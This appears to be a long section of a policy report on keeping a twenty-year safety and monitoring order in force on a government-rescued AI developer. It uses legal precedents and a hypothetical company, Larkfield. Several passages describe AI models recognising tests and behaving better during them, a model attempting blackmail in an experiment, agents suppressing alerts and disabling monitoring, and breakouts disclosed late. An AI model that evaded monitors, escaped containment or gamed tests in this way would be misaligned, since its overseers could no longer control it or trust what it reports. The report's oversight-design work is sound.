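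Prosecutors are also supposed to consider the harm that a conviction would do to employees, customers and others who did nothing wrong. This concern grew after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was convicted in 2002 and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. He later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute.

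It is reasonable for the government to avoid destroying a company that thousands of innocent people rely on. But if the company expects this restraint, the threat of punishment deters it much less, and raising the maximum penalty may not help. In the table above, a 10% chance of punishment calls for a $20 billion penalty, which the government would be even less willing to impose.

A rescue would make the government more dependent on the developer. A $6.7 billion penalty would equal about a third of a $20 billion loan, and paying it could leave the developer unable to repay the Treasury. If the government also held shares in the developer, the penalty would reduce their value. Officials who had defended the rescue would have a political reason to avoid another crisis.

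Repaying the loan removes the first of these problems, because the Treasury no longer has money at risk. Punishing the developer may therefore be easier in year four than in year two, if the order still applies. But by then the military or other agencies may rely on the developer's models, as they rely on Boeing's aircraft.

One remedy is to use sanctions whose consequences the government can accept. The FAA used two very different ones after the door plug blew out. One was a $3.1 million fine, which also covered hundreds of other quality violations. It was the legal maximum but equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. Boeing paid it in January 2026, and the payment did not become public until September, according to Ryan (2026) in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*.

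The FAA also limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build, and did not lift the cap until October 2025. The cap directly affected Boeing's sales and gave the company a reason to fix its factories quickly. It did not require a conviction, and Boeing could still supply aircraft.

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to block new releases, or limit the use of the model involved in the breach, until the monitor confirmed the problem was fixed. Hospitals, businesses and government agencies could keep using the older models, if those were safe. The developer would lose money every day, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate.

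The order should also specify who imposes the sanction. The Treasury would be a poor choice while it was waiting for repayment, and so would any agency that bought the developer's models. A separate regulator could impose the first restriction automatically after a failed test, and the restriction would stay in force unless the developer persuaded a court to lift it.

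## Keeping an order in force for twenty years

An automatic restriction on a developer lasts only as long as the order behind it. Over twenty years the company will probably ask for relief, the agency will get new leaders and the technology will change. Some changes to the order would be sensible, since a containment test written in 2027 may be useless by 2035. It is hard to allow such changes without also making the order easy to end.

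### Who can change an order

A company under a court decree can ask the judge to change it under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a judge may release a party from a judgment that it has already satisfied, that rests on an earlier judgment a court has since reversed, or that is no longer fair to keep enforcing.

In Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail (1992), the Supreme Court explained when a decree becomes unfair. Officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with one inmate per cell. The number of inmates outgrew the plans, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. The trial judge refused, relying on an older case that seemed to require proof of a "grievous wrong". The Supreme Court told him to use a more flexible test. The party asking for the change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and the new terms must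 be suitably tailored to that change.

A party normally cannot get relief from an order by citing something it anticipated when it signed. The drafters of an AI order could therefore record that both sides expect models to become more capable, tests to cost more and competitors to release models without the same checks. The developer would then find it hard to cite any of these as a reason for relief. *Rufo* concerned a public jail, but in 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington applied its test to the decree that had broken up AT&T.

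A judge can also make a decree stricter. In 1968, the Supreme Court held in a case against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation that a judge could order further measures if an antitrust decree had failed to restore competition.

An agency order is easier to change. Under section 5(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can modify its own order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if changes in the facts or the law require it or if the public interest requires it. Prosecutors often have the most freedom, because their agreements usually let them release a company early, as Boeing's does.

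| Instrument | Who can loosen or end it early | Who can tighten it | Whether a judge must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | Judge, usually at a party's request | Judge, usually at the government's request | Yes |
| FTC consent order | FTC | FTC, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing | No, but the company can appeal |
| Deferred or non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors | Prosecutors can extend it if its terms allow; new duties need the company's consent | Only to dismiss a charge |
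| Contract with a survival clause | Government and company together | Government and company together | No |
| Statute | Congress | Congress | No |

The 2020 Facebook order is hard to place in this table because it is partly a court decree and partly an agency order. Meta and the government have been arguing since 2023 about who can change it.

### The FTC's attempt to tighten the 2020 order

On 3 May 2023 the FTC proposed much stricter terms for Meta. It relied partly on the gaps that the first assessment under the order had found. It also alleged that Meta had misled users about how long apps they had stopped using could go on receiving their data. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the proposed changes included:

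- strict limits on how Meta could use information from children and teenagers;
- a ban on releasing any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps;
- a requirement to get users' express consent before changing how Meta used their data;
- a duty to report its own violations of its commitments.

The ban on new products would have been severe, but a government might want a similar condition for an AI developer that requires an outsider's approval before each release.

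Meta asked Timothy Kelly, the judge who had approved the 2020 settlement, to stop the FTC from pursuing the proposal. He refused on 27 November 2023, reasoning that he had ordered Meta to pay $5 billion and consent to a new FTC order, but had not ordered it to obey the terms of that new order. Two days later Meta filed a separate lawsuit arguing that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional. Another judge declined to halt the FTC while that case continued, and in June 2025 he agreed to pause the case, partly to await other rulings on the commission's structure, according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*.

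Meta also contested the proposal before the FTC itself. The commission rejected four of its arguments on 10 January 2025.

| Meta's argument | The commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Section 5(b) covers only orders issued after a hearing, and a consent order involves none | It covers any order issued under section 5; Meta had agreed to waive the hearing |
| Facebook's 2011 settlement expressly allowed modification, but the 2020 order does not | The power comes from the statute, so an order need not mention it |
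| The FTC was really enforcing the order, which only a court can do | It was seeking new duties for the future, not penalties for the past |
| A consent order is a contract, so one side cannot rewrite it | Facebook accepted modification in 2011, and the FTC acts for the public as well as being a party |

The argument over the missing clause is the most useful for anyone drafting an order, because one sentence in the 2020 order could have prevented it. At a hearing in November 2024, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya asked why Facebook's consent from 2011 should not still apply. Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, answered that the 2020 order had replaced the earlier one and that the parties must have left the clause out intentionally, according to the FTC's published transcript (2024).

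Andrew Ferguson, then one of the commission's two Republicans, asked at the same hearing why the agency had not tried to hold Meta in contempt instead, and worried that a company could be "on the hook forever" if the FTC rewrote an order after each violation, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Protests FTC Plan to Update Privacy Settlement*. Yet Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that the FTC had the power to rewrite an order. He wrote that enforcing an order means compelling a company to obey it, which rewriting the order does not do.

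In its January decision, the commission did not decide whether the facts justified the new terms. Meta (2024) had argued that they did not, because conditions had not changed and the public has an interest in settlements being final. The commission also left the courts to decide whether the 2020 order was the agency's or Judge Kelly's.

### The appeals court's ruling and the hearing of November 2026

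The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, answered part of that question on 16 May 2025. Kelly had signed a five-page document in 2020, and Facebook's detailed privacy duties were in an appendix called Attachment A. The judges had to decide whether the attachment was part of Kelly's order. If it was, he had kept jurisdiction over it under the *Kokkonen* rule on settlements.

The wording was ambiguous. The title of Kelly's order referred to "injunctive relief", and the only such relief was in the attachment. But the attachment carried the FTC's heading and an FTC official's signature, and took effect when the agency published it. Writing for the three-judge panel in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Randolph (2025) resolved the ambiguity by consulting the opinion Kelly wrote when he approved the deal. Kelly had praised the order for spelling out Facebook's obligations precisely,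 although nearly all of them were in the attachment. He had also warned that he might impose a harsher penalty if Facebook broke the attachment's terms. The panel therefore held that the attachment was part of his order and reversed his 2023 ruling.

The panel decided only that Kelly had jurisdiction, and sent Meta's claims back to him. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* read the opinion more broadly, to mean that a court can enforce the privacy terms but the FTC can no longer modify them.

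Meta then renewed its request for an injunction. "The FTC may not modify a final judgment entered by an Article III court," it wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. (Article III of the Constitution establishes the federal courts.) Meta also argued that it had bargained for a court to oversee the settlement and would lose that oversight if the FTC went ahead.

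The government opposed the request in April 2026. It argued that Meta had negotiated in 2020 knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify its own orders and let a company challenge the changes afterwards in an appeals court, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The government was still pursuing the case more than a year into a Republican administration, although commentators had suggested in 2024 that Republicans might drop it. Meta could still face a ban on using minors' data to target advertisements or train AI, according to Yuan and Swift's *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

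At a hearing on 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer told Judge Kelly that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Kelly had apparently not ruled by late November.

Both sides have a reasonable case. An agency should not be able to rewrite a judge's order, and the appeals court has now held that the privacy terms are part of a judge's order. But Kelly's order also required Meta to accept an FTC order, and the law lets the FTC modify its orders. Meta could probably obey both the original terms and the modified ones, because the FTC mostly wants to add duties.

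If Meta wins, the FTC can still ask Kelly to tighten the terms or punish a proven violation as contempt. If the FTC wins, companies may be less willing to settle. At the argument in November 2024, the appeals judges asked why any company would make a deal that the agency could later reopen, according to Law360's *USA v. Facebook, Inc.*

The delay has already done some damage, because the two sides have spent three and a half years, more than a sixth of the order's term, mainly arguing over who may change it. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. A rescue order should name one decision-maker for changes, set a deadline for the decision and state whether the new terms apply during an appeal.

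### How the FTC released Rytr

Loosening an order can be much quicker. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving users the means to deceive people with fake reviews. A consent order that became final that December barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials. The order was due to last twenty years.

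The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, after about a year. It said that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency was to review its orders for such burdens.

The FTC had a respectable argument for ending the Rytr order. A review-writing tool has honest uses, and Ferguson, who was chairman by the time the order ended, had voted against the case in 2024 partly for that reason. But the FTC based its decision on the original complaint and the government's AI policy, not on how Rytr had behaved under the order. A safety order for an AI developer could end the same way after a change of policy, even if the developer's models had become more dangerous.

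Rytr's release was also easy because nobody involved opposed it. A company has good reason to go to court when an agency tightens an order but not when the agency ends one, and the people the order protected usually have no right to object.

### Presidential control of the FTC

In Trump v. Slaughter, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot limit the president to removing FTC commissioners "for cause". The decision overruled Humphrey's Executor (1935), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the commissioner in the case, had dissented from the 2019 Facebook settlement.

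The ruling does not cancel any FTC order, but a president who wants to release a company from one can now replace commissioners who refuse. A president who wants stricter enforcement has the same power, so the main effect may be larger policy swings after elections. An order signed in late 2026 would run through five presidential inaugurations before expiring in 2046.

Congress could try to avoid this by creating a new AI safety agency, but it probably could not protect the agency's leaders from removal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices hold no executive power and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples. A twenty-year order therefore seems safer with a court than with an agency.

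### The Justice Department's retreat from monitors

Prosecutors have also become less willing to keep companies under supervision. The Justice Department ended Glencore's two monitorships in March 2025, about 21 months into a three-year term. The monitors would normally have used the final year to decide whether to certify the company's compliance programme. Glencore's guilty pleas remained in place.

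Two months later the Criminal Division turned this approach into a policy. In its May 2025 memo on monitors, the division capped their fees and told prosecutors to impose a monitor only when the expected benefits outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. In a separate memo the same day, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the division, told prosecutors to limit corporate agreements to three years except in very rare cases. He also told them to review agreements regularly and consider ending them early. Prosecutors who follow those instructions are unlikely to agree to a twenty-year term.

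On 10 March 2026 the department issued a corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal prosecutors. It follows the Criminal Division's approach, under which a company that reports its own offence, cooperates and fixes the problem can often avoid prosecution. Without a prosecution or an agreement, a monitor usually has nothing to supervise.

The department argues that monitoring had become too expensive and had no clear limits. Glencore's bill and some companies' complaints to GAO support this. Releasing a company that has improved is also fair, and the prospect of early release gives others a reason to improve quickly. There is little evidence that monitors reduce crime, so the department cannot easily show that the monitoring it is giving up was worth the money.

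However, the same lack of evidence makes it hard to know when a monitor is no longer needed. Prosecutors can't observe the accidents a monitor prevented, so if they consider only what they can measure, such as the invoices a company's lawyers show them, they will tend to release companies too early.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how a second agency can limit the effect of an early release. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws, and accepted a monitor for three years. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing an early end to this monitorship with the Justice Department. But Binance had also accepted a five-year monitor in a separate settlement with the Treasury's financial crimes office, and prosecutors could not end that monitorship by themselves.

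### Thirty years of oversight at the Teamsters

The best example of a long-lasting order involves a labour union, the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents truck drivers and many other workers. In 1988 the Justice Department sued the union under a federal racketeering law, alleging that the Mafia controlled its leadership. The two sides settled in March 1989, just before trial.

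The settlement was a consent decree with no fixed end date. It prohibited union members from associating with organised crime and let them vote directly for their national leaders. Three court-appointed officers handled discipline, investigations and elections. In 1992 a three-member Independent Review Board took over the anti-corruption work. The attorney general chose one member, the union chose another, and those two chose the third.

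The overseers acted even against a leader who had campaigned as a reformer. Ron Carey won the union's first direct election in 1991. An election officer overturned his 1996 re-election because his campaign had benefited from union money, and the union expelled him in 1998 after the board brought charges. A jury later acquitted Carey of lying about the scheme.

His successor, James P. Hoffa, wanted to end the oversight. The union set up its own anti-corruption programme in 1999 to show that it could police itself. But the programme's head, Edwin Stier, resigned in 2004 and accused Hoffa of obstructing it. The union denied this, and the decree continued for another decade.

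In January 2015 the government and the union agreed to phase out the consent decree over five years. The union had to keep independent disciplinary officers, with their powers written into its constitution. The transition ended in February 2020, nearly 31 years after the settlement, a period that spanned five U.S. presidencies.

Several features probably helped keep the order in force. A judge had to approve any major change. The work belonged to a board that could replace its members, so it did not depend on one monitor or official. The government would not agree to leave until the union had done more than promise reform.

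The Teamsters decree is only one success, so it does not show how often long decrees survive. No administration wanted to look soft on the Mafia, whereas a future government may see an AI developer as a national asset. Corruption also looked much the same in 2015 as in 1989, but an AI order would need far more frequent revisions, and each would be another chance to weaken it.

### The odds of lasting twenty years

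Even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone ends the order or empties it, meaning that it still exists but has no practical effect. An order could be empty because nobody has replaced the monitor, for example, or because the agency has stopped acting on the reports. The chance that the order survives all twenty years is:

> 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

With a yearly risk of 10%, the chance falls to 12%.

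| Yearly chance of ending or emptying | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 12% |

These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk. Rytr's order lasted about a year and the Teamsters decree nearly 31 years, but this report includes both because they are unusual.

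The risk would also vary from year to year. If it were 15% in the first year of each of five presidential terms and 2% in each of the other fifteen years, the order would have about a 33% chance of lasting all twenty years. Most of the risk would fall in those five first years, so the drafters should avoid scheduling a review or a change of monitor in any of them.

A second order, held by a different government, would help considerably. If each order had a 36% chance of surviving and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 59% with two orders and 74% with three.

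But the risks would not be fully independent, because Congress could pass a law that overrode the states' authority over AI and also weakened the federal order. Suppose such a shared event has a 2% chance each year of ending every order, and each order's total yearly risk is still 5%. The chance that at least one order lasts twenty years is then about 52% with two orders and 60% with three.

### Giving several governments the power to enforce

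Meta's experience shows how much a second enforcer can matter. The 2019 settlement released Facebook from federal claims over its 2012 order, but New Mexico was not a party to it and sued in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In September 2026 a jury found 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection laws, and in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). The penalty was five times the federal one, but it came to only about $580 per violation, out of a maximum of $5,000.

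Meta plans to appeal, so the state may never collect the full amount. The company's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the ruling made it "all but impossible to do business" in New Mexico. His complaint points to a problem with having several enforcers, since each could demand a different safety test or punish the developer for the same failure without considering the others' penalties. A rescue order could reduce this problem by giving every enforcer the same tests and the same monitor's reports, and by requiring a court to take earlier penalties into account.

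The August 2026 settlement between Meta and 29 states offers a more orderly model, with a single consent decree that lasts ten years. It includes a $75 million fund for the states' investigation and litigation costs, according to Hunton. Money of this kind could help states keep enforcing an order when their budgets are tight.

A separate injunction bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* notes that the attorneys general can enforce it without first proving a new violation of consumer law. The same term would suit an AI developer, since a state could then act on a false safety claim even if the federal government had lost interest.

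### Making early release depend on evidence

If a court entered the order, the agency could not end it alone, as it did with Rytr's. This protection is limited when the company and the government ask for release together. The judges in the Facebook and Boeing cases both had serious doubts but accepted what the government wanted. Those decisions concerned a settlement and a criminal charge, and a judge may have more freedom over an existing decree. Still, a judge who hears only from two parties that agree has little basis for refusing.

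The order should therefore ensure that the judge hears from someone else. It could require the monitor to file a public statement, before any early release, on whether the developer had met its obligations. It could also give states that were parties to the order a right to object. The judge could also invite the monitor and the developer to criticise each other's accounts, as Judge Alsup did at the end of PG&E's probation.

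Reviews on set dates would help keep the tests current. The 1953 decree against United Shoe Machinery set a date about a decade later for both sides to report to the court on its effects. Either side could then ask for changes but had to file evidence about the state of the market. The government used this review to argue that the decree had not done enough, and its request led to the 1968 ruling that a judge could order further measures.

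Ten years between reviews would be too long for AI testing methods, which might need a review every year or two. It would be safer to separate these technical updates from the question of whether the order should continue. The monitor could propose new tests every year, and the court could settle any dispute within, say, 60 days. The parties could reconsider the order as a whole only in years five, ten and fifteen. If they could not agree on a change, the existing terms should stay in force, so neither side could end the order by refusing to negotiate.

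Reviews can also weaken an order. Suppose an order has a 5% risk of ending each year, and each of the three major reviews adds a 10% chance of removing its main requirements. Its chance of lasting twenty years would fall from 36% to 26%. If the reviews also made the order more practical and cut the yearly risk to 3%, the chance would be about 40%. Reviews are therefore worth having only if they substantially reduce the pressure to end the order between reviews.

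A developer that wants early release from the order should have to prove that release is safe. It could be asked to show three consecutive years without a failed containment trial or an unreported serious incident, confirmed by a testing team that had not worked for the monitor. Repaying the loan, changing managers or complaining about the cost would not be enough. The government would have to meet the same test if it asked for the developer's release.

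The order could also end in stages, as the Teamsters decree did. The monitor might move from quarterly to yearly tests, then to random checks, and return to the full programme if the developer failed one. Relaxing oversight too early would be much easier to reverse than ending it completely.

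## A monitoring order for a rescued AI developer, worked through

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains advanced AI models, borrows heavily to build data centres and runs out of money. The Treasury agrees to lend it $20 billion and wants safety duties that last twenty years. Investigators have found that Larkfield told customers its experimental models could not reach the internet, although some could. The government can therefore accuse the company of deception and ask a court to enter a consent decree on the day of the loan.

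Larkfield's monitor could borrow methods from the organisations that already evaluate AI developers from the inside, though those organisations still depend on the developers' goodwill.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

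Under Anthropic's main arrangement with outside evaluators, announced on 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

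OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff they interview and can withhold information on technical, security or commercial grounds |
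| METR | Looks for harmful or disobedient behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers one training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Examines the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

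Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. As Zvi points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although that is a monitor's main job. He still welcomes the agreements as a possible first step, and OpenAI describes them as a first phase.

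By early December 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its voluntary pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had voluntarily admitted evaluators but not given them the same access as employees.

### What outside reviews have achieved

Auditing AI developers is a very new practice. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to regard its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to publish its findings, and did not expect them to affect release decisions.

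METR later began reviewing developers' arguments about risk. For its review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. But a reviewer can still take a lot on trust. Another Anthropic report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey. METR saw some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

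Direct tests have produced clearer results. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, run with Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. One or two skilled people can therefore find weaknesses within weeks, although nobody knows how many they missed.

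### The White House accord and the state audit laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to an independent board committee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who published the full text, doubts that the committees will help unless their members are well informed and willing to act.

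The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty. It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. It allows that the government might later make these steps law. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

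California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register with the state from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations.

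Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although one lets an audit help reduce a company's liability for harm. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside the leading developers. An Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028.

Candidates for Larkfield's monitor could come from California's register. The order would still have to settle the questions that the accord and the California laws leave to the company, such as whether to have an audit and what happens after a bad one.

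### Why AI is harder to monitor than privacy or emissions

Volkswagen's road testers could test one car from the production line and know that thousands of others were nearly identical. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the tests go out of date too. Many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots answering a user, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Such tests reveal little about an agent that works for hours with software tools.

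Few outsiders can do the testing. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

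Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. That same month, OpenAI described security incidents during outside tests of its models. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access to make a cyberattack test realistic. In another, the testing firm Irregular had misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be offline.

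The hardest problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025 Scale AI, a data and testing company, ran a version of an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional user. The model's written reasoning identified the scenario as a test even after the researchers had changed all the names, and stopped mentioning a test only after several more revisions. Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* reports that when Anthropic asked the model in the original experiment to consider whether it was being tested, it answered 65% of the time that it thought it was.

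A model's ability to recognise tests could badly weaken a containment test. Suppose a model escapes in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 65% of the trials. Its escape rate during testing falls to 0.35%, so its chance of passing all 300 trials rises from about 5% to 35%. The assessor would need about 850 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing an escape. If the model recognised every trial, no number of trials would be enough, and only records from everyday use could reveal the problem.

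Volkswagen's software also recognised tests, but its engineers had written it to do so. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so Larkfield's order should not require proof that anyone meant to cheat.

The tests also need to be good enough for a judge to rely on. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, in July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of secret misbehaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Researchers who run these tests reply that extreme scenarios show what a model is capable of, even if it might never do the same in ordinary use. Such evidence is useful for research but a weak basis for a penalty. Larkfield's assessor should write down the pass mark before each test and run a comparison, such as the same task with no reason for the model to escape.

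### Larkfield's legal form and four duties

The FTC and several states file a joint complaint about Larkfield's false claims, along with a proposed consent decree. The decree lasts twenty years, and the court expressly keeps jurisdiction for the whole term. Any of the states can enforce it without the FTC. A separate contract with the Treasury covers executives' bonuses, which have less to do with the complaint.

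The decree has four permanent duties. Each has a test that the court can change.

| Permanent duty | Test in the first year | Immediate result of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every AI system inside the environment that Larkfield has authorised for it | The assessor runs 300 hidden containment trials every 90 days | Larkfield cuts off the system's tools and network access within 24 hours |
| Report serious incidents within three days | The monitor reads a random 1% of the systems' work sessions and compares them with Larkfield's reports | The monitor reads more sessions, and Larkfield pays a higher penalty |
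| Keep logs and alarms that AI systems cannot disable | Two outside specialists attack them for three weeks, twice a year | Larkfield fixes serious weaknesses within 14 days or suspends the agents they affect |
| Let outsiders test each major system before its release or wide internal use | The monitor completes a published list of tests within 30 days | Larkfield cannot release or widely use the system until it passes |

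"AI system" covers experimental and internal systems, groups of agents that work together, and anything an affiliate runs for Larkfield. This avoids the gap in Volkswagen's monitorship, which left out Porsche.

The three-day deadline addresses a common failing, late disclosure. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out.

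The duty to protect logs is also based on a real problem. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint against the company. But METR found weaknesses at both companies it tested, so a rule that allowed no weaknesses would probably put Larkfield in breach immediately. The draft instead punishes Larkfield for leaving a serious weakness unfixed.

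The monitor's random sample is much better at finding widespread problems than isolated ones. If a problem appears in 100 sessions, a 1% sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If it appears in only one session, the chance is 1%. The monitor therefore also needs to search for particular warning signs and hear from staff.

### Larkfield's monitor and what it can see

The government draws the monitor at random from a list of qualified candidates, and Larkfield pays the fees into a government-controlled fund. Each monitor serves five years.

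Suitable monitors would be hard to find. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it may not need or want the job.

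The monitor also needs a large enough team. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell sells security services, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point. The illustrative budget would pay for 30 people for the first three years, at $32.4 million a year, and 10 people after that, at $10.8 million a year.

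The draft gives the monitor these rights:

- It can use the same code, training records and internal tools as an employee who studies similar questions. METR proposed this standard in October.
- Once ten Larkfield employees can use a model, at least one member of the monitor's team can use it too. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggested this rule, which is easy to check from access records. Larkfield could evade it by limiting a model to nine people, so the draft gives the monitor immediate access to any model that uses tools.
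- It chooses whom to interview. Managers may not attend, and Larkfield may not punish anyone for answering.
- It always receives logs, test results and original incident reports. Larkfield can withhold privileged legal advice and customers' identities.
- It can inspect a model's architecture on a secure computer at Larkfield's offices if it gives a written reason.

A court-appointed lawyer settles disputes over access within ten days.

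The protection for employees could matter more than it seems. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be afraid to talk to evaluators.

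The monitor has security duties of its own. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes allowing access only from approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to study. Larkfield's monitor would have to follow both practices, and its staff could not also work for a rival developer. According to Reuters, negotiators discussed having the developers' employees watch the evaluators at work. The draft order prohibits this because Larkfield could see where an investigation was heading. Instead, a government security officer checks the monitor's access records.

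The monitor sends each draft report to Larkfield, the FTC and the states on the same day, and publishes a summary every six months. Larkfield can ask the monitor to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. If the monitor thinks Larkfield has asked to remove too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the details.

### Larkfield's penalties and early release

Larkfield's basic penalty for an escape or an untested release is $200 million (1% of the original loan) or 1% of its annual revenue, whichever is higher, so the penalty can rise as the company grows.

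An automatic penalty could encourage Larkfield to hide an escape. The draft therefore halves the penalty to $100 million if Larkfield reports the escape on time, and doubles it to $400 million if Larkfield conceals it. A company that considered only money would report the escape if:

> $400 million × chance of discovery > $100 million

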